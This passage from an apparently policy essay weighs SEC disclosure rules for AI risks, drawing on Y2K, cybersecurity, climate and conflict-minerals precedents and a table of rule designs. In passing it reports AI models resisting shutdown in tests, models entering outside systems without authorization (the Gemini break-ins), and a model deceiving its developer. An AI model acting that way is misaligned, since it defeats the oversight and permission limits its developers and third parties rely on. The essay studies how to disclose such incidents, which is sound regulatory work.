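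These objections make the argument about outsiders a weak reason for an SEC rule, though not for some other law. A better reason for an SEC rule is that an accident could ruin one developer while the rest of the market survived.

### Materiality, testing and security

Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors are the best evidence for Atkins's view that existing rules are enough. But SpaceX's prospectus, written under the same standard, contains no warning about AI resisting human control, which is evidence against that view.

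The SEC has sometimes used a fixed threshold to make disclosure more consistent. Under Item 103 of Regulation S-K, a company that is party to a government environmental case must disclose it unless it reasonably expects any penalty to be below $300,000. The company may choose a higher threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is lower. Such sums are trivial for a large oil company. The SEC could set a similar threshold for AI incidents, but Peirce contends that the agency cannot require companies to disclose immaterial information unless Congress tells it to, so opponents would probably sue.

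A more worrying objection is that a rule could discourage testing. If companies had to report every time a model resisted shutdown in a test, those that tested less would have less to report. Lawyers might advise researchers not to write down bad results. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring companies to state how many tests they ran, so that 2 failures in 10 runs would not look better than 20 in 10,000. Congress could also protect companies from private lawsuits over the results. Neither measure would entirely remove the incentive to test less or leave results unrecorded. A separate duty to test would do more, but securities law does not provide one.

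The security objection is easier to meet. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help hackers, but the SEC's cybersecurity rule already lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response. Criminals have still made use of that rule. In November 2023, before the rule's new reporting deadline took effect, a ransomware group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it said it had attacked, had failed to report the incident.

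### The wrong regulator, or the wrong companies

The SEC employs mostly lawyers, accountants and economists, who are poorly placed to judge a test of whether an AI model resists shutdown, while the Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers. Senate negotiators were considering giving the commerce secretary power to demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and to send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

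The SEC already relies on outside specialists for technical subjects. Mining companies, for example, must base their estimates of mineral reserves on the work of a "qualified person", usually an engineer or geologist. A rule on AI could likewise require an outside evaluator's findings. Evaluators might refuse because named experts face liability under Section 11. Unlike geology, AI evaluation is also not an established profession with agreed methods.

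Another objection is that stricter rules would encourage developers to stay private. Strauss and colleagues blame the 2012 JOBS Act for making this easy. The act raised the usual limit on a private company's shareholders from 500 to 2,000 and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money can also count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes.

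Having to add a page about AI incidents would probably not have stopped Anthropic from listing, since the company accepted Section 11 liability for its whole prospectus to raise an enormous amount of money. The objection that disclosure rules discourage listing is stronger for a developer that can choose to stay private, as OpenAI did for a decade. A rule that applied only to listed companies would also give an advantage to developers that stayed private, which is a reason for Congress or the states to cover them too.

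### The Year 2000 problem, hacking and climate change

Older software stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing this problem in 1997, but many companies still disclosed little. In 1998 the Commission itself explained how existing rules applied. A company had to discuss the problem if its assessment was incomplete, or if the consequences would be material without counting its repairs. The discussion had to cover the company's readiness, past and expected costs, the "most reasonably likely worst case scenario" and contingency plans.

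The conditions that triggered disclosure would suit AI well. A developer could not stay silent because it had not finished assessing a model, and it could not dismiss a danger by assuming that its safeguards would work. The Commission also got companies to quantify their spending without writing a new rule. Congress helped by limiting the use of statements about readiness in lawsuits, although in securities suits this protection did not cover statements in SEC filings.

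The comparison is far from perfect, because the flaw was well understood, the date it would take effect was known, and programmers could count the systems they had repaired. Few serious failures followed, so the outcome cannot show whether the warnings were accurate.

Cybersecurity disclosure rules took longer. SEC staff issued guidance in 2011, and the Commission issued its own in 2018. The SEC still found incidents that appeared in the press but not in the victims' filings, and in 2023 it adopted binding rules. Strauss and colleagues think these rules have worked because reports are now faster and more comparable, and that the earlier guidance made the rules easy to adopt. Some companies at first reported too much, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to stop using the new disclosure item for incidents they had not found to be material.

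Enforcement probably also contributed. In October 2024 Unisys, a technology company, paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described hacking risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. The SEC did not need the 2023 rule to bring that case, which supports Atkins's view that general principles can be enough when officials are willing to enforce them. freewritings.law suggests reviewing the results of the cybersecurity rules before writing any for AI.

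The climate rules show how easily a large project can fail. The SEC issued guidance in 2010 but did little to follow it up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 14 of more than 41,000 SEC comment letters between January 2014 and August 2017 concerned climate disclosure. In March 2024 the Commission voted three to two to adopt detailed rules. The rules required companies to report material climate risks, and larger companies to report material greenhouse gas emissions as well.

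Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rules within a month. It stopped defending them in March 2025, after the change of administration. That September the appeals court put the case on hold, saying in effect that the SEC had to decide what to do with them. The rules had not been formally repealed as of January 2026, but Mondaq's update concludes that they will not take effect. A broad AI rule that passed on a party-line vote could be abandoned just as quickly.

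### Compelled speech

The conflict minerals rule shows how the wording of a disclosure requirement can go wrong. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to require companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and estimated that it would initially cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion. The rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

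A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that label in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies express a message, and the court thought the label forced a company to "confess blood on its hands". The rest of the rule survived, and companies still file reports. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a securities filing will protect outsiders.

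Courts accept some compelled statements more readily if they are purely factual and uncontroversial. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, applied this standard and rejected a First Amendment challenge to an SEC rule requiring companies to explain why they bought back their own shares. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism.

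An AI rule would therefore be safest if it required facts, such as the number of times a model entered an outside system without authorization. Requiring a company to state that a model had "not been found to be safe" would repeat the mistake of the conflict minerals rule. Requiring a probability of extinction would make a company take a position on a question that its own staff dispute. Even requiring the phrase "resisted shutdown" could cause trouble if the company believed its model had misunderstood the instructions, so a rule could instead require disclosure of the instructions and what the model did next.

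The share-buyback rule failed anyway, because the court found that the SEC had not properly assessed its costs and benefits. For an AI rule, that assessment could be a greater obstacle than the First Amendment, because the SEC would have to justify disclosure about disasters that have not happened and whose probability is disputed. A rule requiring companies to disclose incidents would be easier to defend, since by late 2026 there were real incidents to study.

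### Designs and their gaps

| Design | Who could adopt it | What it would add | Whom or what it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff guidance | SEC staff | Questions for companies to consider, with no new duty | Private developers; companies that ignore it |
| Instruction under Item 105 | SEC, after public comment | Catastrophic harm and loss of control as named subjects | Private developers; conglomerates that judge the risk immaterial |
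| New item in Regulation S-K | SEC, after public comment | A regular account of incidents, tests and oversight | Private developers; events between reports |
| Incident item in Form 8-K | SEC, after public comment | A report within days | Private developers; foreign companies that file other forms |
| Safety-spending figure | SEC, accounting standard-setters, Congress or a state | A yearly amount or share | Private developers, unless a legislature covers them |
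| Filing of reports made under state law | SEC, after public comment | Published safety documents alongside the accounts | Private developers; reports that states keep confidential |

Congress could require any of these by law and extend the duty to private companies. Staff guidance is the quickest option because it needs no vote by the commissioners, but staff are unlikely to issue it while their chairman opposes the idea. The Year 2000 guidance suggests that staff guidance on AI would work better if the Commission itself backed it and if it listed specific questions.

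An instruction under Item 105 would be easy to issue and would make it harder for a company like SpaceX to claim that it had never considered the subject. It would probably also lead law firms to copy a standard paragraph about loss of control from one prospectus to the next. A new item in Regulation S-K could require counts, dates and changes since the last report, which are harder to copy. To avoid burdening other businesses, the SEC could apply the item only to companies that train frontier models, using the computing and revenue thresholds in state law.

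**An incident item in Form 8-K** could cover break-ins by a company's model at other organizations, which the cybersecurity rule mostly does not cover. If the item had required a report within four business days of the company learning that its model had entered an outside system, Alphabet would probably have had to disclose the Gemini break-ins by early August 2026, about six weeks before Google confirmed them. It would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both private at the time.

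What triggers disclosure matters as much as the deadline. If companies had to report only material incidents, Alphabet could reasonably have stayed silent. If they had to report every unauthorized action by an agent, investors would receive thousands of notices about trivial events. A rule limited to cases where a model entered an outside system would be easier to apply, but it would miss a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network.

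**A safety-spending figure** could be required by more bodies than the other designs. The Financial Accounting Standards Board could add it to the notes to the accounts, where auditors would check it, and the SEC could ask for it in MD&A. Becker's bill goes further by requiring a minimum share for safety as well as a figure. That would make the definition of safety work far more contentious, since a developer below the minimum could comply by relabelling ordinary research. A disclosure-only rule would create less pressure to relabel.

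**Filing the reports that state laws require** would cost the least, because developers must write them anyway. The SEC could ask a listed developer to attach its published safety framework and, once Illinois's audits begin, the auditor's summary. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) warns that companies already face lawsuits and regulatory trouble if such documents conflict with what they tell investors. Attaching them would make conflicts easier to find, and might prompt the writers of both sets of documents to compare them before publication.

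Companies would probably make their frameworks vaguer if every sentence carried full securities liability. The SEC could reduce that incentive by letting companies "furnish" the documents instead of "filing" them. Furnished documents avoid some of the liability that applies to filed ones and do not automatically become part of a later registration statement, but investors can still sue over fraud in them.
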